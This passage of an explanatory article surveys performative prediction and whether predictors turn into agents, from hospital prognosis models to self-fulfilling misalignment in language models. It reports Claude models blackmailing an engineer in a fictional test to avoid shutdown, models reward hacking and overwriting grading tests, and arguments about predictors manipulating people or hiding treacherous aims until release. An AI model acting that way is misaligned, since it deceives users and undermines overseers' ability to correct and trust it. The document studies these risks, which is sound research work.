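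Hardt proves that if the penalty is large enough, such a model converges to something proportional to the part of the outcome that doesn't depend on predictions, here the video's quality. It can therefore rank videos correctly. But people watch this video for 16.7 minutes, five times as long as predicted, so the model has become stable but inaccurate about watch time. An engineer can correct for this by comparing successive updates. The second update, 0.8, was 0.4 times the first, and multiplying that ratio by 5 gives the predictions' influence on watch time, 2. This works only if the influence stays the same between rounds.

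Oesterheld and colleagues reject such penalties for forecasters whose job is to report probabilities, because adding a penalty means the scoring rule is no longer proper, even when nobody reacts to the forecast. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that a strong penalty may remove the meaningful stable models.

A model that influences outcomes is also harder to evaluate. According to *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), the same quantity that determines whether retraining converges also determines whether a forecaster can give reliable margins of error afterwards. In *Performative Learning Theory* (2026), Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues describe a worst case in which the people in a forecaster's sample fulfil its predictions while the wider population does the opposite. For example, an app's current users might follow its predictions, leading the developers to wrongly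 conclude that new users will too. Rodemann and colleagues find a basic trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

### How people respond to being predicted

Most of this work is theoretical. Kehrenberg and colleagues report that few studies involve real reactions, partly because people may take years to respond to a new model. Researchers usually take an existing dataset and add an invented rule for how people would react.

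In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested people with a version of Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about a predictor. Box A contained 1 dollar. Box B contained 3 dollars if an AI system had predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it had predicted they would take both. The contents were fixed before the participant chose, so taking both boxes always paid a dollar more than taking Box B alone. A participant might still take only Box B, reasoning that a good predictor would have foreseen that choice.

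The four studies had 1,305 participants. In the first, 41 percent took only Box B when they believed an AI system had predicted their choice, compared with 26 percent when a random wheel had determined the contents. In the second, 42 to 45 percent did so with the AI system and 15 percent with a random generator. Chatting with the AI system beforehand made no significant difference. Across both studies, the supposed prediction multiplied the odds of taking only Box B, and so giving up the dollar, by 3.39. This reduced participants' earnings by 10.7 percent if Box B was full and 42.9 percent if it was empty.

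The third study used imagined situations, such as deciding whether to attend a second job interview when the first company has already predicted your choice. People chose the equivalent of taking only Box B in 11 percent of cases when there was no prediction, 27 percent when an AI had made one and 37 percent when a human expert had. Predictions by human experts had a slightly larger effect than predictions by AI, so the effect is not specific to AI.

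In all these studies, participants chose without knowing what the prediction was. The results show that people reason differently when they think their choices have been predicted, but the studies did not test how people act on a published forecast. The AI system also made no real predictions, since the researchers fixed its answers in advance.

The fourth study came closer to a public forecast, because participants played five rounds and learned the prediction after each one. For half of them, the AI system always predicted that they would take both boxes, and they increasingly did. Its accuracy across all participants rose from 50.7 to 59.2 percent, although its predictions never changed. Naito and Shirado call this a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the payments explain much of it. A prediction of "both" left Box B empty, so anyone who took only that box got nothing and had good reason to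 change. Even so, 31 percent of the group predicted to take both boxes took only Box B in the last round, twice the share in the second study's random condition.

### Accurate prognoses that do harm

In medicine, a prediction can affect a patient's outcome even if the patient doesn't know about it, because doctors act on it. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, compare two kinds of hospital model. One predicts which patients will soon be readmitted, so that staff can follow up with them after they go home. If the follow-up works, the patient isn't readmitted and the prediction turns out wrong. The other predicts which patients will die. Doctors may respond to a poor prognosis by replacing life-saving treatment with supportive care, and the patient then dies as predicted.

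van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that a model can harm patients in this way and remain accurate after deployment. Suppose that a hospital has 100 seriously ill patients and a model that labels 50 of them "likely to die". With full treatment, 30 of those 50 would die, along with 10 of the other 50. The model is right about 70 patients. Now doctors withdraw treatment from everyone with the label, and 45 of them die. The model is right about 85 patients, and 15 more people are dead.

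If the model had put the labelled patients' risk at 60 percent, a more careful check would reveal that 90 percent of them died. But the usual response is to retrain the model, and the new one would put their risk at 90 percent. The new model is performatively stable, because its forecasts match the deaths that the hospital's policy produces. As long as doctors withdraw treatment from every labelled patient, the hospital can't tell from its records how many would have survived with treatment.

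The readmission model has the opposite problem. The more patients it helps, the more of its warnings turn out wrong. A hospital that chose between models by their accuracy after deployment could therefore discard a useful model and keep a lethal one. The hospital can tell them apart only by comparing what happens to similar patients under different decisions.

### Performative power

How much a forecaster can gain by misreporting depends on how much the forecast changes what people do. In 2022, Hardt and others called the ability to steer a population through predictions **performative power**. Fybish and Susnjak describe it as a measure of a firm's impact on people's behaviour, and note that a firm with high performative power can steer people towards whatever is most profitable. The video platform has this power because it decides what people see. It could lower its prediction error by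 learning people's tastes or by showing them videos that make their tastes more predictable.

Competition can reduce this power. Oesterheld and colleagues analyse a prediction market, where traders bet on an outcome and the price serves as the forecast. If each trader has only a small effect on the price, the market's forecast is close to honest. Similarly, if readers in the theatre example follow the average of ten critics, each critic's influence falls from 0.6 to 0.06. The tenth critic's best-scoring forecast is then off by at most 3 percentage points, whatever the other nine announce. If they all announce 0.5, the tenth critic's best-scoring forecast is also 0.5.

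## Whether a predictor becomes an agent

A predictor counts as an agent here if it chooses its outputs for their effects. The theatre critic could lower the expected error by announcing that a play was certain to be a hit, but only by choosing announcements for their effect on readers. A program trained to predict might never learn to do that. People who think it would learn this give several different reasons, each of which depends on different facts about how engineers train and use the program.

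### Choosing among self-fulfilling answers

Abram Demski's 2019 story *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* is about a machine that learns to predict almost anything, and the people who begin to wonder whether it will also steer events. Because people act on its forecasts, a question can have several correct answers, as in the example of the three-depositor banks. If the machine gives whichever correct answer leads to the smallest errors, it is choosing futures because they are easy to predict.

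*Predictors as Agents* describes a system that watches an AI laboratory through a camera and predicts what the camera will show. The staff consult it, so its predictions influence what it later sees. Suppose Bob suspects his colleague Alice of plotting against him and asks the system what she will do. If it predicts that she will denounce him, he spreads rumours about her, and she denounces him. If it predicts that she will support him, he makes peace with her, and she supports him. The post argues that the system would output whichever prediction made events easier to predict. A far more powerful system might find a speech that made its listeners behave in a very predictable and disastrous way.

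The post's author later withdrew this argument. Suppose the system answers by drawing one outcome at random from its probabilities, and it gives denunciation 70 percent and support 30 percent. Over many such quarrels, it predicts denunciation 70 percent of the time. Every prediction comes true, so 70 percent of its new training data are denunciations. The system's probabilities already match these data, so training on them does not shift the probabilities toward either outcome.

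This is so even if peace is much easier to predict. Suppose that denunciations lead to messy feuds, whose details cost the model an average of 2 points on the logarithmic score, while reconciliations cost it nothing. If p is the probability it gives to denunciation, its loss on the new data is:

−0.7 · ln p − 0.3 · ln(1 − p) + 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 0

The details add 1.4 whatever p is, so the loss is lowest at p = 0.7. The model can improve only by getting better at predicting feuds. Steering would pay if the training also counted how p changes the mix of events:

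−p · ln p − (1 − p) · ln(1 − p) + 2p

This loss is 2.01 at p = 0.7 and 0 at p = 0, where every quarrel ends in peace. The original argument assumed the system would minimise this loss, but ordinary training minimises the loss on data it treats as fixed. The author still expects odd results, because the model's mix of answers will reflect whatever its learning method favours, such as simplicity.

The 70/30 mix also stays put only if both predictions are equally good at fulfilling themselves. Vanessa Kosoy described a case where they aren't, in the comments on John_Maxwell's *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019). Predicting A brings about A 99 percent of the time and B otherwise, while predicting B always brings about B. If the machine predicts B a share f of the time, the share of B among the outcomes is:

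f + 0.01 · (1 − f)

This is slightly more than f, so the machine raises f to match. That raises the share of B again, and the cycle repeats until the machine predicts only B. This happens even though the machine has no preference for B and computes its predictions as if they had no effect.

How fast this happens depends on how the machine is trained. A machine that retrained only on its latest batch of outcomes would halve its share of A predictions about every 69 rounds. Kosoy's machine gives all past outcomes equal weight, so halving that share would take about 2¹⁰⁰ times the data it started with, which in practice it would never get. If predicting A brought about A only 80 percent of the time, 32 times the starting data would be enough.

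A person can also supply the feedback. In the same discussion, Demski imagined someone who often does what the machine predicts. Consulting it makes their behaviour a little more regular, the machine learns the new pattern, and the person makes habits of the predictions that work well as suggestions. This process settles on a fixed point, where the person does what the machine predicts, without either the person or the machine searching for one.

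John_Maxwell doubted that a predictor would single itself out in this way. Its world model might contain a machine that makes accurate predictions, but only as one more object. To predict its own next answer, it would have to simulate itself simulating itself, and would either never finish or fall back on a rough guess. A critic answered that training favours simple models, and that a model which needs to represent itself would reuse its own prediction machinery rather than store a second copy. Another commenter, Lukas Finnveden, traced their disagreement to the training setup. A model gains nothing by allowing for its own influence if the data existed before it made any predictions, but it can do better by allowing for it if engineers have it predict future events and score it after they happen. Finnveden was most confident of this for training that makes random changes and keeps whatever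 works.

### Accuracy by any means

A broader argument for agency applies even to a predictor that had no influence on anything during training:

1. Hard prediction problems call for general abilities, such as deciding what to pay attention to and which line of thought to pursue.
2. Training shapes thousands of these small decisions to serve accuracy.
3. A capable enough predictor will know that it can also gain accuracy by changing the world, for example by seizing control of a camera and making it show a blank picture for ever.
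4. The natural way for it to generalise is to treat this as one more means to accuracy.

Critics reply that training doesn't select for accuracy in that unrestricted sense. With D(θ) again standing for the data that model θ causes, training can judge an alternative model θ′ by either of two losses:

ordinary training: Risk(θ′, D(θ))

training that rewards steering: Risk(θ′, D(θ′))

Ordinary training keeps the data fixed during each round and improves the model by following the slope, or gradient, of the loss. The gradient of the steering loss has two parts, one for how a change to the model affects its errors on given data, and one for how the change affects the data. Ordinary training calculates only the first part. It therefore removes a change that makes today's prediction slightly worse, even if the change would make next year's much easier.

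In *Partial Agency*, Demski applies the same reasoning to the inside of a neural network. Suppose a slightly false answer to one question loses 0.1 points but makes a later question easier, which raises the score there by one point. The later gain strengthens whichever parts of the network exploited the easier question, and these needn't be the parts that made it easier. Parts that exploit it without losing the 0.1 points do best, so the manipulation tends to disappear. It can survive in reinforcement learning, which credits earlier actions with later rewards.

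Demski adds that this doesn't rule out an "inner optimizer", a planner that training has produced inside the network. If a single planner gave both answers, it would get credit for both. One commenter pointed out that the argument covers later questions but not the current one. A network might come to aim for a low number in the computer memory that records its error, and tamper with that memory once it could. Another commenter thought training very unlikely to produce this aim, because the network would need a detailed model of the computer it runs on to represent it, and training would first find simpler aims that gave the same answers.

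Defenders of the argument from generality also reply that a planner might give honest predictions throughout training, either because it can't yet do anything else or because it knows that engineers are watching, and begin to steer only after release. Its predictions during training would then be no different from those of a model that never steers. Critics answer that the same could be true of a model that crashes after release, or that shows everyone a picture of a paperclip, and nobody expects those. Gradient descent also improves a model in small steps, so before it produced a planner that could always tell training from release, it would produce planners that sometimes mistook training for release. Those planners would steer during training and lose accuracy, and training would weaken their planning.

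The critics have shown that ordinary training does not reward steering, but not that it trains steering away. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) that historical data contain no cases where the model's own prediction changed the outcome. The data also contain no cases where it could have changed the outcome and didn't. When people later ask about a future that the answer will affect, the model has to generalise, and the training data don't determine how.

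Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned from past share prices and must predict a price one year ahead for investors who will act on the answer. If the model selects a prediction that will still be right after they act, it may predict a fall, which causes a sell-off that makes the prediction true. The most accurate predictions of this kind would describe very stable worlds, and these could be worlds in which people have died, because living people are harder to predict. Hubinger and colleagues argue that if people refused to help fulfil forecasts of disaster, this would favour futures that merely look good. It may not even prevent futures that look bad, because each investor who hears that the price will fall does better to sell, although all of them would prefer it to rise.

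### Short-sighted and far-sighted training

Researchers call a system **myopic** if it ignores the future, but the word covers several properties, and language models have only some of them. *How LLMs are and are not myopic* distinguishes three. A model may not represent the future at all, it may represent the future but optimize only the accuracy of its next prediction, or it may be "consequence-blind", meaning it ignores the effects of its predictions.

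Language models do look ahead. Working out how the opponent would answer helps a model predict the next move in a record of a chess game. Training also rewards calculations that help predict later words, because the network can reuse them when it reaches those words. After reading "The Eiffel Tower", a model already retrieves the tower's location, although the next word is probably "is". The post's author and colleagues trained four ordinary networks and four in which they blocked this reward, with between 117 million and 1.5 billion parameters. Blocking it reduced performance only slightly in the smallest networks and more in the larger ones. They describe the experiments as preliminary and give no figures.

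Training a model to predict existing text does not reward it for making text easier to predict. Suppose that half of all training texts begin with 0 and half with 1. After a 0, the next digit is always 0. After a 1, it is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An accurate model has an average total loss of 1.04 nats over the two digits. If the model instead assigns a 90 percent probability to 0 as the first digit, its loss rises to 1.55. Favoring 0 does not make the second digit easier to predict, because training always supplies the real first digit, not the model's guess.

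This protection depends on people having written the training texts without the model's help. Training is consequence-invariant when none of its signals depend on the effects of a prediction. Training on old human text comes close to this, but less so as more of the data comes from similar models. Developers commonly follow it with reinforcement learning, which scores text the model itself has written. If reinforcement learning rewarded predictability in the example above, the model would learn to write 0 every time.

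### Agents among the hypotheses

Kosoy raised a separate worry about predictors that consider a very wide range of hypotheses. Some of these might describe an intelligent agent with aims of its own. Such an agent could predict correctly to gain the predictor's confidence, then, on an occasion that mattered, give a prediction designed to have irreversible effects in its favour. A false prediction would lower the predictor's confidence in the hypothesis, but possibly too late, and a self-fulfilling one would raise it.

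As long as an honest hypothesis and a treacherous one make the same predictions, Bayes' rule offers no defence, because every observation raises or lowers the predictor's confidence in both by the same factor. Suppose the honest hypothesis has 99 percent of the predictor's confidence and the treacherous one 1 percent, and the predictor answers each question by drawing one hypothesis at random. The treacherous hypothesis then has a 1 percent chance of giving the answer on the occasion it has chosen for a false prediction. If the predictor draws the honest hypothesis instead, the false prediction does no harm and still counts against the treacherous one. The danger therefore grows with the number of treacherous hypotheses and with the predictor's initial confidence in them.

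Kosoy gives a reason why that confidence might not be tiny. A powerful predictor may take seriously the hypothesis that its whole world is a simulation run by someone else, who decides what it observes. An agent elsewhere could then influence the predictor by running such simulations, if the predictor can work out what the agent would want it to say. This is the most speculative part of the argument, and it also assumes a predictor that keeps a list of hypotheses and weighs them by Bayes' rule. Kosoy accepts that realistic learning programs don't do this, but thinks they must approximate it in some sense. Whether a neural network contains anything that corresponds to a hypothesis that predicts accurately until a false prediction would serve an agent's goals is an empirical question, and the argument gives no way to check.

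### Predicting agents and ranking actions

A predictor can behave like an agent without having aims if it is predicting an agent. For example, a model that continues a story about a schemer will write out the schemer's plans. Hubinger and colleagues are most concerned about models predicting other AI systems. They had a version of GPT-3.5 write an article on the future of AI and then complete a sentence about who wrote it. The model completed it with "an AI writer", but with "Sophia" when the sentence came at the start of the article. They acknowledge that the model's later training may have made it more likely to describe itself as an AI.

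As AI improves, accurate predictors should attribute more good work to it. In 1990, the most likely source of an exceptionally strong game of chess was a pair of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was a computer. The same reasoning applies to conditioning on success, which made the gambling agent infer that it would be lucky. Suppose someone asks a model to continue a document from next year that fully solves the problem of making AI safe. If the chance of people writing such a document by then is 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a hostile AI system publishing a convincing fake is 1 in 2,000, then a document like this has a one in three chance of being the fake. An accurate model should therefore write the fake about a third of the time. This can happen even if the model isn't hostile, can't get the fake exactly right, and has seen no such system in its training data, as long as it assigns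 some probability to one existing.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that asking for such predictions is safe unless dangerous AI systems are likely to exist anyway, so the method by itself does little to lower the overall risk. They prefer to have models predict what people would write.

People can also build an agent around a predictor. Suppose officials use one to predict how many citizens will look happy on the city's cameras under each of a hundred policies, and always adopt the policy with the highest number. The predictor is as passive as before, but together with the officials it works like an expected-utility maximiser whose utility is the number of happy faces on camera. A policy of showing the cameras recordings of smiling people would get the highest number. Hubinger and colleagues give a similar example, from work by the AI researcher Paul Christiano and others, and conclude that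 planning directly with such a predictor is unsafe unless people can find out what information it has beyond what the cameras show.

This route doesn't depend on any surprising claim about training. Accurate forecasts make the problem worse, because they make the search for high-scoring policies more effective. Officials could reduce the risk without changing the predictor by comparing only a few policies that people had proposed for ordinary reasons. They would then be far less likely to come across the recordings than if they searched through millions of policies.

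### When outputs become inputs

Active inference suggests another way a predictor could become an agent. A language model in its basic training resembles an active inference agent that perceives but never acts. Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023), in *Predictive Minds*, think it differs from an agent that also acts only in degree, because the model's outputs affect the world once people use it. In 2023, there was no fast path from these effects back to the model's training.

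Kulveit and colleagues list three ways that models' outputs could feed back into training, each forming a tighter loop than the one before. Developers may train new models on web pages that older models wrote, train a chatbot's next version on its conversations with users, or update a model continuously as people respond to it. The researchers expect models to learn more about themselves from tighter loops. They compare a model to a person who sees only the feeds of dozens of security cameras and wants to know which figure is them. Knowing their own hair colour would help, but it would work better to wave a hand and see which figure waves.

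They also expect a "drive to modify the world" to emerge from reducing prediction error alone. *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, an earlier essay mostly based on Kulveit's ideas, is more guarded. It calls the claim that model outputs act on the world "borderline obvious", expresses moderate confidence that the loop from these effects back to the model will close, and labels its account of the consequences speculative. It also denies that a model in such a loop must "want" anything. In its example, a model finds a very good way to explain a formula. Many users learn the explanation, and it spreads to papers and blogs. When developers train the next model on those texts, the training strengthens the calculations that produced the explanation.

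This process resembles natural selection more than planning, and it favours whatever gets copied most. Suppose that a model gives one explanation 10 percent of the time and a rival the rest of the time, that readers repost the first twice as often, and that the next model learns only from the reposts. The first explanation's share rises to 18 percent in the next model, then to 31, 47 and 64 percent in the three after that if the pattern repeats. If readers reposted both equally often, the shares would stay the same on average, even if one explanation were easier to predict. A closed loop can therefore make the world's text more like a model's output, but whether it favours truth, charm or predictability depends on what people choose to pass on.

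Part of the loop has closed since 2023, because newer models now train on older models' outputs. *AI Cannibalism Can Be Good* describes this as common practice, and not especially harmful. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, a language model probably trains on far more of earlier models' answers and reasoning than any person has ever read of another person's writing. As a result, successive models come to resemble one another. This isn't evidence that models choose their outputs in order to have later models train on them.

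### Learners that altered their own data

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested how a learner's training setup affects whether it changes its own data. They built very simple environments in which a learner could improve its results either by doing the task or by making the future task easier, and they counted making the task easier as a failure.

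In one prediction problem, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction is 0 for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be exactly 0 on the next step. If both numbers have a variance of 1, a learner that predicts 0 for both has an expected squared error of 2. A learner that always predicts just over 0.5 for the one number has an expected squared error of about 1.25 for that number and none for the other, so it lowers its total error by giving a false prediction every time.

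The other environment was a prisoner's dilemma that the learner plays against its own past self:

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always gives half a point more immediately, but cooperating adds a whole point to the next reward. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. Krueger and colleagues set their learners to optimize only the present reward, so the learners should have defected.

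Ordinary learners passed both tests almost every time. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. The reward and the way each learner learned stayed the same, but many populations now made false predictions or cooperated with their future selves. Failure was most common with large populations and frequent copying. A large population is more likely to include a few learners that happen to give up reward now for more later, and the outer loop copies them because it compares results after the later reward has arrived.

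Cooperation also appeared when the outer loop copied learners after every step, before they could benefit from having cooperated. Krueger and colleagues' explanation is that a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated on the last step, so it tends to have a good score. For example, suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0. One switches to defecting and scores 0.5, so the loop copies it over a second learner. On the next step, the copy scores 0.5 because the second learner had cooperated before, while the original defector falls to −0.5. The loop then replaces the original with its copy, and the cycle repeats without defection spreading further.

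Learners can fail even without an outer loop. The researchers tested Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs, the learners came to cooperate most of the time, and some were still cooperating in longer runs of 50,000 steps. They repeated their favoured action most of the time, so when they were rewarded for cooperating, they had usually cooperated on the previous step too. These runs used an artificial starting point, with one invented memory of defecting and a first state of having cooperated. Without it, the learners always learned to defect.

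The proposed remedy, "context swapping", moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so the benefit of its investment goes to another learner. With context swapping, none of the 30 Q-learners cooperated most of the time, and failures under population-based training fell close to the level of ordinary learners. With only ten learners and copying after every step, cooperation still reached 20 percent.

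Context swapping failed in a more realistic test. Krueger and colleagues simulated a news service with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users became more interested in the topics they were shown, and used the service less if they disliked what they saw. The service's program learned to predict what users would click. Twenty of these programs ran side by side, with or without copying every ten steps. With copying, they became accurate sooner, and the users' interests and the mix of users changed faster. Often only one type of user was left after a few hundred steps. Among equally accurate programs, copying was associated with larger changes above 60 percent accuracy and smaller changes below it. Swapping had little effect on these changes, perhaps because each copy of the service had developed its own audience and needed different predictions.

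These learners were tiny. The one that played the prisoner's dilemma had a single adjustable number, and none of them had a model of the world or made plans. The experiments therefore provide little evidence about whether intelligence leads to steering. They do show that selecting among predictors by their later results can be enough to produce it, and organisations routinely select predictors this way. The hospital that keeps whichever model proves most accurate after deployment runs this kind of outer loop, regardless of who trained the models or how carefully.

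### Tests on language models

In *Testing for consequence-blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS unit test* (2023), Krueger proposed running the prisoner's dilemma on language models. Krueger preferred training the model further on the game, with rewards only for the present step, to describing the game in a prompt, where the result might depend on the wording. If the model still cooperated with its future self, Krueger would consider this fairly strong evidence that it was malign. However, the model may be imitating people, who routinely cooperate for the sake of the future. It was also probably trained on the 2020 paper and could recognise the test. A commenter questioned whether anyone can yet separate a model's own behaviour from that of a character it is simulating, and Krueger suggested using tasks far from anything in the training data, perhaps in an invented language.

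*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) bears on the question indirectly. The researchers trained the language model Qwen3-8B to say whether its answer would change if they removed part of the input, such as a hint. They based the target explanations on the model's behaviour before this training and did not update them as the behaviour drifted. When they added a penalty that kept the drift small, the model's explanations fitted its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Where the two called for different explanations, the model's explanations fitted the new behaviour in 79, 82 and 63 percent of cases on three tasks. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted further and the explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

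A model that describes itself could also become accurate by making its behaviour fit its descriptions. Guo and colleagues ruled out one version of this, in which the behaviour becomes easier for any outside model to explain. When they changed the model's behaviour with separate training, its explanations changed to match without new examples. This suggests that the explanations followed the behaviour, at least in that case. But the explanations had no effect on anything the model later had to predict, so the experiment created no incentive to use them to steer outcomes.

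Developers can also make predictability a goal on purpose. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) describes fine-tuning small language models so that their failures become easier to forecast. This may well be useful, but unlike ordinary predictive training, it rewards models for changing the behaviour being forecast.

| Route to agency | What it requires | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the self-fulfilling answer that is easiest to predict | Training or selection that counts how predictions change later data | The author of *Predictors as Agents* withdrew the argument for ordinary training; Krueger and colleagues produced similar behaviour in tiny learners with an outer loop |
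| Drifting towards the most self-fulfilling answer | Repeated training on outcomes that earlier predictions influenced | Kosoy's mathematical example, in which the drift can be extremely slow |
| Using general abilities to influence the world | A planner inside the model that training neither rewards nor removes | Argument only; the training data leave the question open |
| A treacherous agent among the hypotheses | A learner that considers hypotheses containing agents and gives them real weight | Argument only |
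| Predicting agents | Ordinary training on text by or about agents | Hubinger and colleagues found GPT-3.5 attributing its own article to an AI |
| Ranking actions by forecast | No special training, only people who carry out the top-ranked action | Follows from the definition of expected utility |
| Closing the loop between output and input | Later models that train on the effects of earlier outputs | Training on earlier models' text is common; the predicted drive to change the world is speculative |

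## Language models that act out what they predict about themselves

Developers turn a language model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding good answers through reinforcement learning. But a model that has only been pretrained to predict text can also play an assistant. If someone types "You are an AI assistant" followed by a question, the model continues with whatever it predicts an AI assistant would write. Because that prediction is also the model's answer, a belief about how AI systems behave can lead it to behave that way.

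*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* describes an early demonstration in which researchers trained GPT-3 on the information that a chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they asked the model to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German.

In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (TurnTrout, 2025), Google DeepMind researcher Alexander Turner argued that bad behaviour could spread in the same way. Many stories and essays on the internet depict AI systems that deceive people or resist being shut down. A model that learns to predict these texts may come to expect such behaviour from AI systems, and therefore from itself. Researchers call this **self-fulfilling misalignment**, where "misaligned" means contrary to what developers and users intend. In Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*, Turner describes the idea as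 still "pretty hypothetical".

### Predicting a character or being one

A language model that acts out what it predicts about itself resembles an agent whose goal is written as a prediction, because in both cases an expectation about behavior produces the behavior. But an active inference agent acts to reduce the mismatch between what it predicts and what it observes, while a language model just writes the words it predicts. It needn't want what it expects, just as an insomniac can be kept awake by the belief that he won't sleep. The source of the expectation also differs. A designer chooses an active inference agent's goal by writing its preference distribution, but a language model's expectations about itself come from evidence about other AI systems, many of them fictional, and nobody chose how the internet portrays AI on average.

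The comparison weakens further once reinforcement learning begins, because rewards make some answers more likely whether or not anyone would have expected them from an AI system. After training, the assistant might still be predicting what a character called Qwen would do, or the character and the model might have become the same thing, so that the assistant acts on everything the model has learned.

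To test whether Qwen3-32B acts out what it predicts about a character, researchers trained it on about 20,000 documents that describe Qwen3 as holding a false belief and make clear that the belief is false. A model that predicts a character should repeat the error when its instructions call it Qwen and avoid it when they call it Claude. When the errors were about obscure biochemistry, the model in most cases repeated them more often as Qwen. This happened much less when the error could hurt the user, such as a false belief about when a toxic gas forms. In another test, the model learned facts from 2025 along with the claim that Qwen3's knowledge ends in October 2024. It cited that cutoff and declined to answer 5 percent of the time as Qwen, 2 percent as Claude, and 17 percent when asked to role-play Qwen.

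The researchers conclude that the model behaves to some extent like a predictor, but "just being Qwen" describes it better. Even the small difference might have another cause, since "You are Qwen3" can work as an instruction to behave like Qwen.

### Changing how AI appears in the training text

In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (2025), Hu, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether descriptions alone can change a model's behaviour. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. The researchers generated one set of documents about a Claude that never does this and another about a Claude that often does. The documents discussed reward hacking but contained no demonstrations of it.

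In the largest model compared, reward hacking rose from 4.7 to 9.1 percent with training on the unfavourable documents and fell from 4.7 to 3.5 percent with training on the favourable ones. In Haiku, a separate model, it rose from 4.1 to 7.2 percent and fell from 4.1 to 2.9 percent. In each of two other models, either the rise or the fall did not occur.

Realistic further training removed the worst effects, such as attempts to overwrite the tests that graded the model's code, but some milder differences remained. Hu and colleagues also trained models to be helpful, after which the models showed very little reward-seeking. They then placed these models in an environment that encouraged cheating. Models trained on the unfavourable documents sought reward much more often than the others, so the helpfulness training had apparently hidden the effect without removing it.

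In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four models from scratch. Each had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on text filtered to remove most discussion of AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, in which AI systems facing high-stakes choices behave either well or badly.

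Tice and colleagues then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two actions to choose from. In one, an AI system is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or, secretly, to the current system's goals. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the scenarios drawn from articles, but the researchers wrote none for the scenarios drawn from textbooks.

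| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The favourable documents had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that no document covered. The evidence that unfavourable text does harm is weaker. A model that chose at random would pick the misaligned action half the time, so the rates of 45 and 51 percent may partly reflect random choice. The extra accounts of bad behaviour also made no difference on the textbook questions. Filtering helped, but the filter removed both favourable and unfavourable discussion of AI, so we can't tell which of the two mattered.

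All four models then went through the same further training on conversations and preferences. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on the favourable documents chose the misaligned action 9 percent of the time on the article questions, compared with 34 percent for the ordinary model. The model trained on documents about bad behaviour also chose it less often than the ordinary model. Adding favourable documents only in the last 1 percent of pretraining worked nearly as well as including them throughout.

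### What later training changes

Two-choice questions are very different from real use. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a harder test with the same documents and a model the size of OpenAI's o4-mini. The researchers trained one copy of the model on 230,000 favourable documents, another on 230,000 unfavourable ones, and a third on neither. They then trained all three with reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and coding, with no safety training.

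On Tice and colleagues' questions, the three copies ranked in the expected order, but closer together. In chat tests, the copies given favourable and unfavourable documents behaved similarly, and as well as or better than the copy given none. When the models worked as agents, their behaviour did not differ significantly on average. Reinforcement learning had a larger effect than the documents in both kinds of test.

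This is hard to reconcile with the idea that models act out what they read, since 230,000 accounts of AI misconduct should then have made a model behave worse. The researchers suggest that reading about misconduct may make the subject more salient, which helps the model learn good behaviour later. OpenAI has also improved a model's conduct in situations very different from those it was trained on by rewarding beneficial traits directly, without first training it on synthetic documents.

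Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) had more success with documents in *Teaching Claude Why*. They investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. They think the main reason was that safety training had consisted almost entirely of chat, so a model given tools and a dramatic plot fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect from an AI in such a story. In a related test, the model behaved worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

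Researchers trained a model on clearly fictional stories about AI systems behaving admirably and on documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character and values Anthropic wants Claude to have. The model's rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In separate runs, the improvement from the constitutional documents lasted through reinforcement learning aimed at harmless behaviour.

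The two companies' experiments differ in too many ways to show why their results differ. Anthropic's documents included descriptions of Claude by name, while OpenAI's scenarios were about AI systems in general, and only Anthropic then added training on harmlessness. Including the assistant's reasons in training examples also seems to matter. When Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on about 10,000 examples of an assistant resisting temptations like those in their tests, misbehaviour fell only from 22 to 15 percent. It fell to about 3 percent when the assistant in the examples also reasoned about its values.

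Beliefs about AI can also affect what a model learns from reinforcement learning. According to *Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2025), models that learn to cheat on their tasks can become misaligned in other ways. Telling the models in one line of their instructions that cheating was acceptable reduced this wider misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, although they still cheated more than 99 percent of the time. The paper's hypothesis is that models learn in pretraining to associate cheating with other bad behaviour.

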